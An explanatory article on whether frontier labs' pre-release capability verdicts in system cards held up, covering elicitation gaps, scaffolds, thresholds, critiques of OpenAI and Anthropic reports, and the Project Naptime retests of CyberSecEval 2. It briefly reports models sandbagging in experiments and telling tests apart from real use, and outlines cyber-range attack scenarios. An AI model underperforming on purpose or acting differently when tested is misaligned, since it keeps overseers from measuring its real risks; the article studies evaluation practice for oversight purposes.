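# How well frontier labs' pre-release verdicts on model capabilities held up after deployment

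## What a capability verdict is and what it means for one to hold up

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Before releasing a new model, these companies test what it can do in areas where skill could cause great harm, chiefly computer hacking, biological weapons and the automation of AI research. They describe the tests and their conclusions in a report that accompanies the release, called a system card or model card. A capability verdict is a developer's published statement, made before release, that a model does or does not have a given ability or reach a given threshold. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI stated in its system card for o3 and o4-mini that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of the three areas the company tracks.

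A threshold is a level of capability at which a company promises, in its own safety policy, to apply stronger safeguards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' policies and found that they often define thresholds with words such as "severe" or "acceptable" and no measurable condition. The policies still have some legal weight. Developers can show compliance with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice that requires such a policy. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own policy, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

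Most of this history concerns negative verdicts, or rule-outs, which are claims that test results show a model to be below a threshold. If a rule-out is mistaken, the company releases the model without the safeguards that the threshold would have required.

### From test to verdict

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how tests lead to a verdict. In outline, evaluators choose tasks, elicit the model's ability, score the results and compare the scores with a threshold, and the company then reaches a verdict. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

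Evaluators cannot stage a real epidemic or a real attack on a power grid, so they choose tasks that stand in for the harm. For hacking, they usually choose a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the model must find a hidden string. For example, it might receive the address of a deliberately flawed website and have to copy the string from a file that ordinary visitors cannot open. For longer work, evaluators often report a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, at which a model succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), put the 50% horizon of the best systems then tested at just over two hours of software work, and the 80% horizon at 25 minutes.

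Other tests measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model's help than without it. If 30% of novices complete a laboratory procedure using only the internet, and 45% complete it when they also have a model, the uplift is 15 percentage points. Uplift can be negative. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, although the programmers believed they were working faster. OpenAI defines its High threshold for biology in terms of uplift. A model reaches it if it gives people with basic technical training "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in making known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

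Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through prompts, tools, training or repeated attempts. An evaluator who lets a model run its code and correct the errors elicits more ability than one who asks for a finished program in a single reply. Much of this work goes into the scaffold (also called a harness), the software that turns a model into an agent by giving it tools, memory and a working loop. A simple scaffold passes the model's commands to a computer, returns the output and asks for the next command until the task is done. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens (words or pieces of words) the model may read and write in one attempt. An agent that reaches the limit has to stop, even if it is close to the answer.

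OpenAI aims to approximate what a capable attacker could get out of the model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, and the best scaffolds available at the time.

The score depends on how many attempts count. Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of solving a task at least once is

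1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

so a task that the model solves 5% of the time on a single attempt has a 40% chance of falling within ten. An attacker who can retry at leisure cares about the larger number. A business that needs the job done right the first time cares about the smaller one.

OpenAI compares the scores of its automated tests with "indicative thresholds", levels of performance that it chose in advance as signs that a model may have reached a capability threshold. An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the results. It can find that the model has or has not crossed the capability threshold, or ask for deeper study, such as laboratory trials or tests by outside experts. The committee weighs all the evidence, including the quality of the tests, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. The verdict is therefore a judgement, so two committees could reach different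 verdicts from the same scores.

### What a failed test can prove

A model that breaks into a test server has shown that it can, but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed on that occasion, with that prompt, those tools and that budget. It may lack the skill, it may have run out of tokens, or the scaffold may have cut off an error message it needed. The score alone cannot distinguish these explanations, though a transcript may help.

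Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish lower bounds on a model's abilities but not upper bounds, because evaluators have no principled way to know whether they have elicited everything the model can do. They give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error) in a benchmark called CyberSecEval 2. When Google's Project Naptime gave GPT-4 Turbo a new scaffold, the model exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The difference between a model's test result and its performance when better elicited is called the elicitation gap, which here was 66 percentage points on a single attempt. The 5% was a benchmark score, not a developer's verdict, but a verdict based on such a score would have been unlikely to hold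 up.

OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that any one-time elicitation is "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use and misuse, and it promises to reassess its tests as techniques improve. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch's commentary on the policy, argues that upper bounds are the whole purpose of the exercise. That seems right, because ruling out a capability means claiming a ceiling on it, and a demonstrated success rate of 5% is compatible with any true ability above it.

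An evaluation result establishes only a minimum for what a model can do. To infer a maximum, a developer has to assume that its evaluators have elicited the model's capabilities about as well as anyone else will. That assumption can be reasonable for misuse by people. Barnett and Thiergart note that evaluators then need only outdo the likely attackers, and may have advantages over them, such as access to a model without safety training or the means to train it further on dangerous tasks. The advantage largely disappears if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It is also weaker against a state with its own experts than against an amateur. Even for misuse by people, Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations justify the assumption. Developers can allow for a moderate gap in elicitation by setting the warning threshold well below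 the dangerous level.

The ceiling also depends on the model's cooperation. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have observed models sandbagging, or performing below their ability in a test, in experiments. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that a model with an ability can behave exactly like one without it, so a safety argument based only on behaviour has to assume the model is cooperating. Chance matters too. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts will fail fifty in a row about 60% of the time, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that for rare enough harms, no practical number of clean trials is informative.

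A successful result may also be due to the scaffold. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built a bug-finding pipeline around a very small model and recovered all nine planted weaknesses. Without the hand-made components, including a stock of prepared exploits, the same model produced no confirmed crashes and identified the right line of code in two cases. They also cite work in which one fixed model passed between 20% and 80% of a benchmark's tasks, depending on the harness. They conclude that offensive capability is a property of the model, the scaffold and the test procedure together. When a new scaffold produces a much higher score, a useful check is to see how well it does with a weaker model.

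### The score, the threshold and the forecast

A verdict combines three claims. The first is that the model got a particular score on particular tasks under particular conditions. The second is an inference from that score that the model's ability is below the threshold in the policy. The third is a forecast that, after release, people who have the model will not be able to cause the kind of harm the threshold describes.

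Educational testing has a similar scheme. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (2024) summarises the view of the measurement theorist Michael Kane that anyone who uses an exam result makes at least three inferences: that the marks reflect the performance, that the candidate would do about as well on similar questions, and that the result carries over to life outside the exam. On this view, validity is a property of the inference someone draws from a score, not of the test itself. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies this view to machine learning. A set of CTFs may be good evidence that a model can solve textbook hacking exercises but poor evidence about its chances against a defended company network.

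Each claim can be wrong even if the others are right. A faulty grader may have marked correct answers as wrong, so that a reported 10% should have been 14%, but if the threshold corresponds to something like 50%, the rule-out still holds. The score may instead be accurate and the inference bad, because the tasks were too narrow or the token budget too small to represent the ability in the policy. Similarly, *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability is really a claim about a testing configuration if it omits how the evaluators elicited that capability. The forecast can fail even though the model is below the threshold as written, if people find a route to harm that those who set the threshold had not considered. It can also overestimate harm, when a model has a dangerous ability but criminals ignore it because older tools are easier to use.

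Sound claims may still fail to connect. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, writes this as

Warr(*C*₁) ∧ Warr(*C*₂) ⇏ Warr(*C*₂ ∘ *C*₁)

which means that good grounds for one inference and good grounds for another do not add up to good grounds for the two in sequence. The end point of one study may not be the starting point of the next. Suppose that a laboratory shows that a model fails a set of hacking exercises, and a criminologist shows that people who fail such exercises seldom carry out serious attacks. Both findings may be correct, but neither covers a person and a model working together.

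The forecast about use usually has the weakest evidence. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap" in which AI systems often do well in tests before release but worse in real conditions. Tests can overstate ability because some models were trained on the test questions and multiple-choice formats allow shortcuts. In one study they cite, an agent wrote code that worked but needed considerable human repair before a real project could use it. They add that tests can also understate ability. Results depend heavily on the prompt and examples, so it is hard to prove that a system cannot do something, and models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

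Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, trace both errors, overstating and understating capability, to how benchmarks work. A task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough to train for, which inflates scores. Scores can also be too low, because a benchmark needs hundreds of runs, which keeps the budget for each one low, and because an agent may fail at a login puzzle or a rate limit that a person could clear in seconds. Kapoor and colleagues gave an agent one real task, to build a simple iPhone app and get it into Apple's App Store. It succeeded with a single avoidable human intervention. The total cost was about $1,000, including $25 for development. One success shows that the task is possible but gives little evidence of how often an agent would succeed.

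A model can be both less useful and more dangerous than its scores indicate, so which error matters depends on the question. Someone buying a product wants to know its average performance, which a benchmark may overstate. Someone worried about misuse wants to know the most the model can do, which a benchmark may understate, since an attacker can retry, spend more and help the model past an obstacle.

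### Four outcomes

Later evidence about a verdict can lead to one of four outcomes. The examples in the table are invented and assume that a lab ruled out a capability based on a score of 10% on a test whose indicative threshold is 50%.

| Outcome | What later evidence about the same model shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Upheld | A serious new attempt finds about the same ability | A better scaffold raises the score to 12% |
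| Score revised, verdict intact | The score moves, but the conclusion still stands | A larger token budget raises the score to 35% |
| Overturned | The conclusion itself was wrong | The score reaches 80%, and the model carries out the attacks that the threshold describes |
| Not yet testable | Nobody has evidence that could settle the matter | The threshold concerns an event that no one can safely stage |

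A verdict does not count as upheld just because nobody has reported a problem. Bengio and colleagues make the same point about red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. They say that finding no risk does not show that the risk is low, especially when the testers had little access or time. Even a verdict upheld by a serious retest is provisional, because a later scaffold may get more out of the model.

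A higher score alone does not overturn a verdict either. If the retest in the table had given 55%, the model would have passed an indicative threshold. In OpenAI's procedure, that is a reason to investigate further, but it does not settle whether the model has the capability. An overturned verdict was not necessarily careless, since the evaluators may have used the best methods available at the time.

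The wording of a verdict limits what could contradict it. "Cannot rule out" is far safer for a company than "does not reach the threshold", which a single convincing demonstration could refute. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out hacking ability at "Critical", its highest level, in a coming model named Astra. Both proof that Astra had this ability and a long run of failures would be consistent with that statement.

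Some thresholds are almost impossible to check before release. One of OpenAI's criteria for Critical self-improvement is that a model brings about a full generation of AI progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. Other verdicts can no longer be tested once a company withdraws a model that outsiders cannot run themselves.

### Results from newer models

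The most common mistake in judging an old verdict is using evidence about a different model. If a company states in January that its model cannot carry out a certain attack, and its new model does so in September, the September result does not contradict the January verdict, which was about the older model. Barnett and Thiergart distinguish evaluating existing models, which people can test directly, from forecasting future ones, whose abilities they can only infer.

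Because models change so fast, a newer model's higher scores can be mistaken for evidence that the verdict on an older model was wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that the length of software task an agent could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, a model released a year later would complete tasks more than three times as long, even with no improvement in elicitation. Outside researchers often test the newest model available, which makes this mistake more likely.

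Verdicts are harder to judge when a company updates a model but keeps its name, or adds web access or other tools after release. OpenAI's framework calls for a new assessment when a change in deployment makes the old report no longer applicable, so a failure under the new conditions may count against the forecast about use without invalidating the original score. Extra computing power is different, because a higher score from the same weights is still evidence about the same model, and many current models do better when they can work longer on a problem.

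Even retesting the same model on the same test can mislead because, as Kapoor and colleagues point out, an agent with internet access has more to draw on each year, perhaps including a published solution to the task. A fair comparison requires the same weights, the company's threshold as defined at the time, conditions the verdict was meant to cover, and a check for whether the answer has since appeared online. Results from a successor are relevant to a separate claim, the forecast that a dangerous ability is still some way off. If the next model has that ability six months later, the forecast was wrong, regardless of what the older model could do.

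## What the system cards concluded before release

The table lists one capability verdict for each of thirteen models, published by their developers between March 2023 and November 2026. Most of the verdicts come from system cards, which usually cover several domains. The exception is Gemini's, which comes from the hacking tests described in Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues, 2024).

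The companies use different scales. OpenAI's first framework, published in December 2023, graded models as Low, Medium, High or Critical. The version in use since April 2025 keeps only High and Critical. Anthropic long graded its safeguards by AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was its standard level until May 2025. A model required ASL-3 if it could help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold described a model that could do the job of a junior researcher at the company.

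| Model and date of card | Domain | Threshold | Verdict | Main test result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Autonomy | None yet | "Ineffective at autonomously replicating" | Failed an outside group's replication tasks |
| Gemini 1.0 and 1.5, 2024 | Hacking | None applied | No evidence of "strong dangerous capabilities" | Solved simple CTFs, struggled with harder ones |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Hacking | Medium | Low | 1% of professional CTFs within 10 attempts |
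| o1, December 2024 | Hacking | Medium | Low | 13% of professional CTFs within 12 attempts |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | AI research | AI R&D-4 | Below; ASL-2 safeguards suffice | 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks |
| o3, April 2025 | Hacking | High | Does "not reach the High threshold" | 59% of professional CTFs within 12 attempts; neither of 2 network attacks |
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Biology | ASL-3 | Cannot clearly rule it out; ASL-3 as a precaution | People's weapon plans scored 63% with the model, 25% without |
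| GPT-5, August 2025 | Biology | High | Treated as High without "definitive evidence" | About level with o3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI research | AI R&D-4 | Below, but harder to rule out | No surveyed employee thought it could replace a junior researcher |
| GPT-5.2, December 2025 | Hacking | High | No "plausible chance" of reaching it | 6 of 9 network attacks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI research | AI R&D-4 | Below, but harder to rule out | None of 16 surveyed employees expected it to replace a junior researcher within three months |
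| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Biology | CB-2 | CB-1 but not CB-2 | Only modest differences from Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | Hacking | Critical | Meets it | With GPT-6.2 Sol, OpenAI's most capable released model for hacking tasks |

The GPT-4o card appeared three months after the model did, although OpenAI had announced at launch that no rating exceeded Medium.

### Firm rule-outs, 2023 to early 2025

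OpenAI had no formal thresholds when it released GPT-4, so its verdict was descriptive. The Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became the nonprofit METR, tested whether the model could copy itself to new servers and acquire resources. OpenAI disclosed in the system card that the testers worked with early versions of the model and could not train it further.

The next hacking verdicts were easy because the models scored low. GPT-4o solved almost no professional-level CTFs, and o1 solved about one in eight. In April 2025, o3 solved 59% of them, so the verdict depended more on a different kind of test. OpenAI (2025) introduced this test, called a "cyber range", in its card for o3 and o4-mini. The model has to attack an imitation company network from start to finish. In the main scenario, it started on one machine inside an online shop's network. It had to find an unprotected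 server, take an administrator's password from it, plant a program on the shop's web server, and use that server's credentials to steal data from cloud storage.

Neither o3 nor o4-mini completed this attack in 30 trials, even when given a rough plan. They succeeded reliably only when OpenAI supplied part of the code. Both also failed a second scenario that OpenAI had made easier, although o4-mini reached the last step unaided. The security firm Pattern Labs tested o3 on its own exercises, and the model solved 16 of 19 easy ones, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. The firm concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

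These results reasonably supported ruling out the capability. OpenAI built both scenarios from known weaknesses, and a model that cannot complete a simplified attack is unlikely to complete a harder one under the same conditions. The weak point is the assumption that the tests elicited the model's full capability, which OpenAI acknowledged by describing the results as likely lower bounds.

### Precautionary classification

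The o3 card was less reassuring about biology. OpenAI wrote that several tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, which would qualify them as High capability. It judged o3 to be below that threshold but expected its models to cross it soon.

A month later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. This was a precautionary classification, meaning that Anthropic applied the safeguards without concluding that the model had passed the ASL-3 threshold for weapons. It had clearly ruled out that possibility for every earlier model but could not do so for Opus 4. Anthropic released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day with ASL-2 safeguards because it judged that model to be below the threshold.

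OpenAI first classified a model as High in biology in July 2025, when it released ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can operate a computer. It gave GPT-5 the same classification a month later. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and that GPT-5 "remains on the cusp" of that ability.

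OpenAI placed o3 below High in April and classified GPT-5 as High in August, although the two models' measured abilities were about the same. GPT-5 scored one percentage point more than o3 on TroubleshootingBench, a test of finding errors in laboratory procedures, while o3 scored higher on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that tested both models, found them broadly similar. OpenAI said it changed the classification mainly to get the organisation ready for future updates that might be more capable. Because the GPT-5 label records a decision about safeguards, later proof that the model was of little use to novices would not contradict it.

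### Verdicts after models began to pass the tests

OpenAI continued to firmly rule out High capability in hacking through 2025. Its firmest statement is in *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published with GPT-5.2 in December, where the company wrote that GPT-5.2 models "do not have a plausible chance" of reaching the High threshold in hacking or self-improvement.

GPT-5.2 scored much higher than o3 on hacking tests. The cyber range had grown to nine scenarios, and GPT-5.2 completed six of them at least once in 16 trials, including the online-shop attack that o3 had failed. Irregular, a security firm, measured average success rates of 83% on finding and exploiting software flaws, 100% on simulated network attacks and 73% on avoiding detection. OpenAI had quoted Pattern Labs' overall judgement of how much o3 and GPT-5 would help an attacker, but for GPT-5.2 it gave only Irregular's success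 rates and costs.

OpenAI defines a model as High if it can develop working attacks on well-defended systems using flaws unknown to the systems' makers, or if it can meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions that have real-world effects. OpenAI's analysis of past incidents suggested that such harm takes three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or escape notice. It tested these skills with CTFs, the cyber range and CVE-Bench, a benchmark of real flaws in web applications. All three tests are easier than the attacks in the definition, because CTFs follow scripted paths, CVE-Bench covers only web software, and the range has no defenders. OpenAI concluded that excelling on all three was "necessary but not sufficient" for High.

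That reasoning is sound, because failing an easy test is evidence against a harder ability, while passing it proves little. But once a model passes a test, that test can no longer help rule the harder ability out. The case that GPT-5.2 was below High therefore had to rest on the results where it still fell short: three range scenarios, part of CVE-Bench, and a CTF score that OpenAI called strong but below its threshold. These results make "below High" a defensible judgement, but they do not clearly support "no plausible chance", especially since OpenAI also described them as lower bounds on the model's capability.

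The self-improvement verdict on the same model had better support. OpenAI defined High in that area as equivalent to a capable mid-career research engineer, and its models scored low on a test that resembled such an engineer's work. They had to diagnose 20 real problems that had each delayed a major OpenAI project by at least a day. The highest-scoring OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, solved 8%.

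Anthropic had more trouble with its own threshold for AI research, because its models were reaching the top scores on the tests meant to show they had not crossed it. It relied partly on a survey of its own staff for Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic, 2025), and did so again for Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). Employees know more about the work than any benchmark can measure, but they are few, they work for the company that wants to release the model, and they are estimating what it could do with tools that do not exist yet.

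Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes long reviews of system cards, reported in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Anthropic expected to treat later models in practice as ASL-4 for autonomy. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he noted that the next model had also saturated the company's hacking tests. He also described how Anthropic reaches a verdict. One team evaluates the model, another criticises the findings, the Responsible Scaling Officer receives them, and the chief executive decides. In a second part of that review, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model under ASL-3 but argued that the process was breaking down and would not reliably give the right answer for Opus 5.

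### CB-1, CB-2 and verdicts by comparison

Anthropic's later 2026 system cards assessed two weapons capabilities separately. In the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, Anthropic defined CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It defined CB-2 as the ability to replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that the model had CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

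The distinction let Anthropic still conclude that its models had not reached the higher threshold. They had passed the lower one or come too close to it for Anthropic to rule that out, so a single yes-or-no verdict would have given readers little information about what the models still could not do. The definitions also changed during the year, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes updated thresholds for novel weapons and the automation of AI research.

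Three weeks after Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same two conclusions about the new model, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 on the biology tests and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying for CB-2. In May, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 had similarly concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such comparisons are an efficient way to assess similar models, but if Anthropic missed an ability in Mythos 5.1, its verdict on Opus 5.5 may be wrong for the same reason.

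On AI research, Anthropic wrote that Opus 5.5 was far from substituting for its scientists and engineers. Its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and it said external testing was consistent with this conclusion. METR (2026), which ran those tests, had access to the model for ten business days and used five tasks. It stated that its work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold, and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary. METR's results therefore give Anthropic's verdict some support, but METR did not check the verdict itself.

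OpenAI's capability ratings rose between July and November 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), published in July, treated the company's new models as High in hacking and biology but not in self-improvement. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages from the November system card that rate GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in hacking and High in the other two areas. OpenAI considers a model Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI's framework requires sufficient safeguards before the release of a High model, and also during the development of a Critical one.

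Labs still ruled out some capabilities, but at higher thresholds or for weaker models than before. OpenAI, for example, found that GPT-6.2 Sol, released alongside Astra, was below the High threshold for self-improvement.

### The argument that the reports do not support their conclusions

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs AI Lab Watch, argued that the dangerous-capability reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly fail to support the companies' claims. He said that the companies seldom explained why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety, and that their poor elicitation made the models look weaker than they were.

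Stein-Perlman's main example of poor explanation was o3 in biology. OpenAI reported four tests, and he wrote that o3 did well on one and matched or substantially beat experts on the rest. He concluded that the results seemed to suggest dangerous capability and certainly did not rule it out. OpenAI never explained why those scores led to its "on the cusp" verdict, or what result would have changed that verdict.

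The scores in the card are more mixed than this summary makes them sound. On open questions about faulty laboratory procedures, every version of o3 scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%, and all but one scored below the median expert's 42%. On practical knowledge, o3 beat 80% of individual experts but not their consensus. On virology questions, it beat the average human score, but so did the much older GPT-4o, so that test could not have distinguished a dangerous model from a harmless one. A committee could reasonably place o3 just below High based on these results. Stein-Perlman's point about the explanation still holds, because OpenAI left readers to reconstruct the reasoning.

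He raised the same objection to the hacking verdict. OpenAI wrote that o3 did not "sufficiently succeed" on professional capture-the-flag hacking challenges but never defined sufficient success, even though its Deep Research system had scored 70%. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4. This does not show that Sonnet lacked dangerous abilities, since Opus might have been well past the threshold. Anthropic had also said in its Claude 3.7 Sonnet card that one biology test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling out dangerous abilities. It used the test again for the Claude 4 models without mentioning this.

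The clearest example of weak elicitation is Anthropic's testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 0.24 for the new model and 0.21 for its predecessor. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for that predecessor on the same tasks. This was 0.30 higher than Anthropic's score, ten times the difference Anthropic found between the two models. Anthropic said its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, which may be correct, but it did not explain the difference. In another case, Google DeepMind first reported about 0.15 on its only AI research test, then got about 0.72 when it recalculated the score to allow several attempts.

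The companies have a partial defence. They do not base a verdict on one number, and a published pass mark could mislead when the test is easier than the threat. Some of their rule-outs were also well supported. Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, and the o3 range results also suggested safety. Six months after his critique, OpenAI answered part of it in the hacking chapter for GPT-5.2 by defining the threshold and listing the weaknesses of each test, but still did not specify what combination of results would make a model High. His evidence shows that readers could not check many of the verdicts, not that the verdicts were wrong, and he did not claim to have shown that any of these models was dangerous.

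### Which version the evaluators tested

A verdict can also rest on tests of a different version of the model from the one released. When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it disclosed that its dangerous-capability tests and the outside red-teaming had used a near-final checkpoint, a saved version from late in training. It had run other safety tests on the released version. OpenAI said the earlier results still applied because both versions had the same base model and the later training improved how well the model followed instructions and formats.

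That is plausible but hard to verify from outside. Using tools correctly depends largely on following instructions and formats, and OpenAI later credited better tool use for part of o3's improvement on CTFs. A small update aimed at convenience could therefore raise a hacking score. The o1 results were low enough that a modest increase would not have changed the rating much, but the same practice would be riskier for a model close to a threshold.

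Later system cards show how much versions of a model can differ. SecureBio tested two versions of GPT-5, one dated July 13 and one dated July 26 that OpenAI had trained not to refuse. On questions about human pathogens, the July 13 version scored 53.7% and the July 26 version scored 42.9%. The July 26 version scored lower on four of the five tests, although it was meant to reveal the model's full ability. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, while OpenAI ran a final round of automated tests on the versions it planned to launch. OpenAI based its GPT-5.2 verdicts on hacking and self-improvement on results from final checkpoints, which avoids the o1 problem.

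Companies also revise system cards after publication, occasionally in ways that affect the evidence. A week after releasing Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic corrected its card to say that one test had an unlimited token budget, not a limit of a million tokens. The original card had therefore understated how hard the evaluators tried to elicit the model's capabilities.

### Reporting against a common standard

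In August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard for what model reports should disclose about biological and chemical tests so that outsiders can judge how rigorous the tests were. It covers what the tests measure, how evaluators ran them and how the results informed decisions.

Measured against these aims, OpenAI's 2025 system cards did best at explaining what the tests measure. For o3, the company gave the number of questions for two of its four biology tests and described the 19 scientists who provided the human comparison for one of them. For GPT-5, it reported that TroubleshootingBench has 52 procedures with three questions each, and gave an indicative threshold of 36.4%, the 80th-percentile score among 12 experts. Stein-Perlman had asked for this kind of pass mark, though this one covers only a single test.

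Reporting on how evaluators ran the tests was less consistent. The o3 and GPT-5 cards list special training to remove refusals among OpenAI's elicitation methods, but the equivalent list for GPT-5.2 mentions only scaffolding and prompting. This difference affected GPT-5.2's result on the practical-knowledge test, where it scored lower than earlier models because it refused more questions. OpenAI calculated that it would have scored 83% if every refusal had counted as a correct answer, which is above the experts' consensus score of 80%, a level no model had beaten. The true figure lies somewhere between the reported score and 83%. The uncertainty did not change the safeguards, since OpenAI was already treating the model as High in biology, but it would have mattered if OpenAI had been using the test to rule out High capability.

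The system cards remained weakest at explaining how test results led to decisions. OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" in biology in April, August and December 2025, but did not specify in any card what would move them past that point.

### What the documents can settle

A detailed enough system card lets readers judge whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but not whether it is true, because the evaluators may have missed something. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent is a small example. In its original card, the agent failed the simpler cyber range scenario in all 16 trials. When OpenAI ran 30 trials for the GPT-5 card, the agent succeeded once. A model that succeeds once in 30 attempts on average will fail 16 in a row about 58% of the time. OpenAI had reported the first result accurately, but without testing the agent again, readers of the first card could not have known that it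 could complete the attack. The one success, on an easy exercise, did not change the verdict.

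## Retests with better agents

Retesting a model on the same tasks with a better scaffold can show directly whether evaluators missed an ability. Researchers have done this several times since 2024, mostly on public benchmarks rather than the private tests behind developers' verdicts. Their results are good evidence of how large elicitation gaps can be, but weaker evidence that any particular verdict was wrong.

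### Project Naptime

In April 2024, researchers at Meta published *CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa et al., 2024), a set of security tests for language models. They wrote software that generates small programs, each with a flaw, and asked models for an input that would exploit the flaw. They generated the programs at random so that models could not have memorised the answers. No model did well, and most scored zero on the buffer-overflow tests. The researchers concluded that language models "aren't likely to disrupt" hacking "in their present states".

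Because the models scored low, Meta concluded that they were not yet dangerous. A developer that rules out a capability reasons in the same way, though the group Meta judged included other companies' models.

Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's vulnerability research team Project Zero, argued that Meta had made the tests unrealistically difficult. A model received a whole program and had to reply immediately with only the answer. It could not reason in writing, run the program or correct an answer that was nearly right, whereas human researchers guess, test the guess and revise it, often many times.

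Their team's Naptime scaffold, the forerunner of Google's bug-finding agent Big Sleep, let a model work more like a person by browsing the code, running calculations in Python and watching the program in a debugger. The model had up to 16 steps per attempt, and the scaffold automatically checked whether it had succeeded.

The table shows average scores on the buffer-overflow tests. A full solution earns 1, and a partial one earns 0.5.

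| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, 20 tries | Naptime, 1 try | Naptime, 10 tries | Naptime, 20 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

Meta had reported a score of 0.05 for GPT-4 Turbo. Glazunov and Brand got 0.02 when they repeated the test with Meta's prompt, so both teams found that the model did badly under those conditions.

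Changing the scaffold raised GPT-4 Turbo's score almost four times as much as allowing nineteen more tries. Switching from Meta's prompt to Naptime added 0.69 with a single try, while going from one try to twenty with Meta's prompt added 0.18.

Every success that Glazunov and Brand recorded with Meta's prompt was a partial solution, which a model could reach by happening to write an answer of the right length. GPT-4 Turbo's score of 0.20 therefore means that it half-solved about 40% of the tasks and fully solved none. They expected scores with this prompt to level off around 0.50, however many tries a model had. With Naptime, by contrast, GPT-4 Turbo fully solved every task within ten tries.

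The 0.69 reflects the combined effect of several changes. Naptime let the model reason in writing, use tools, see the results and continue for several steps, and the published scores do not show how much each change contributed.

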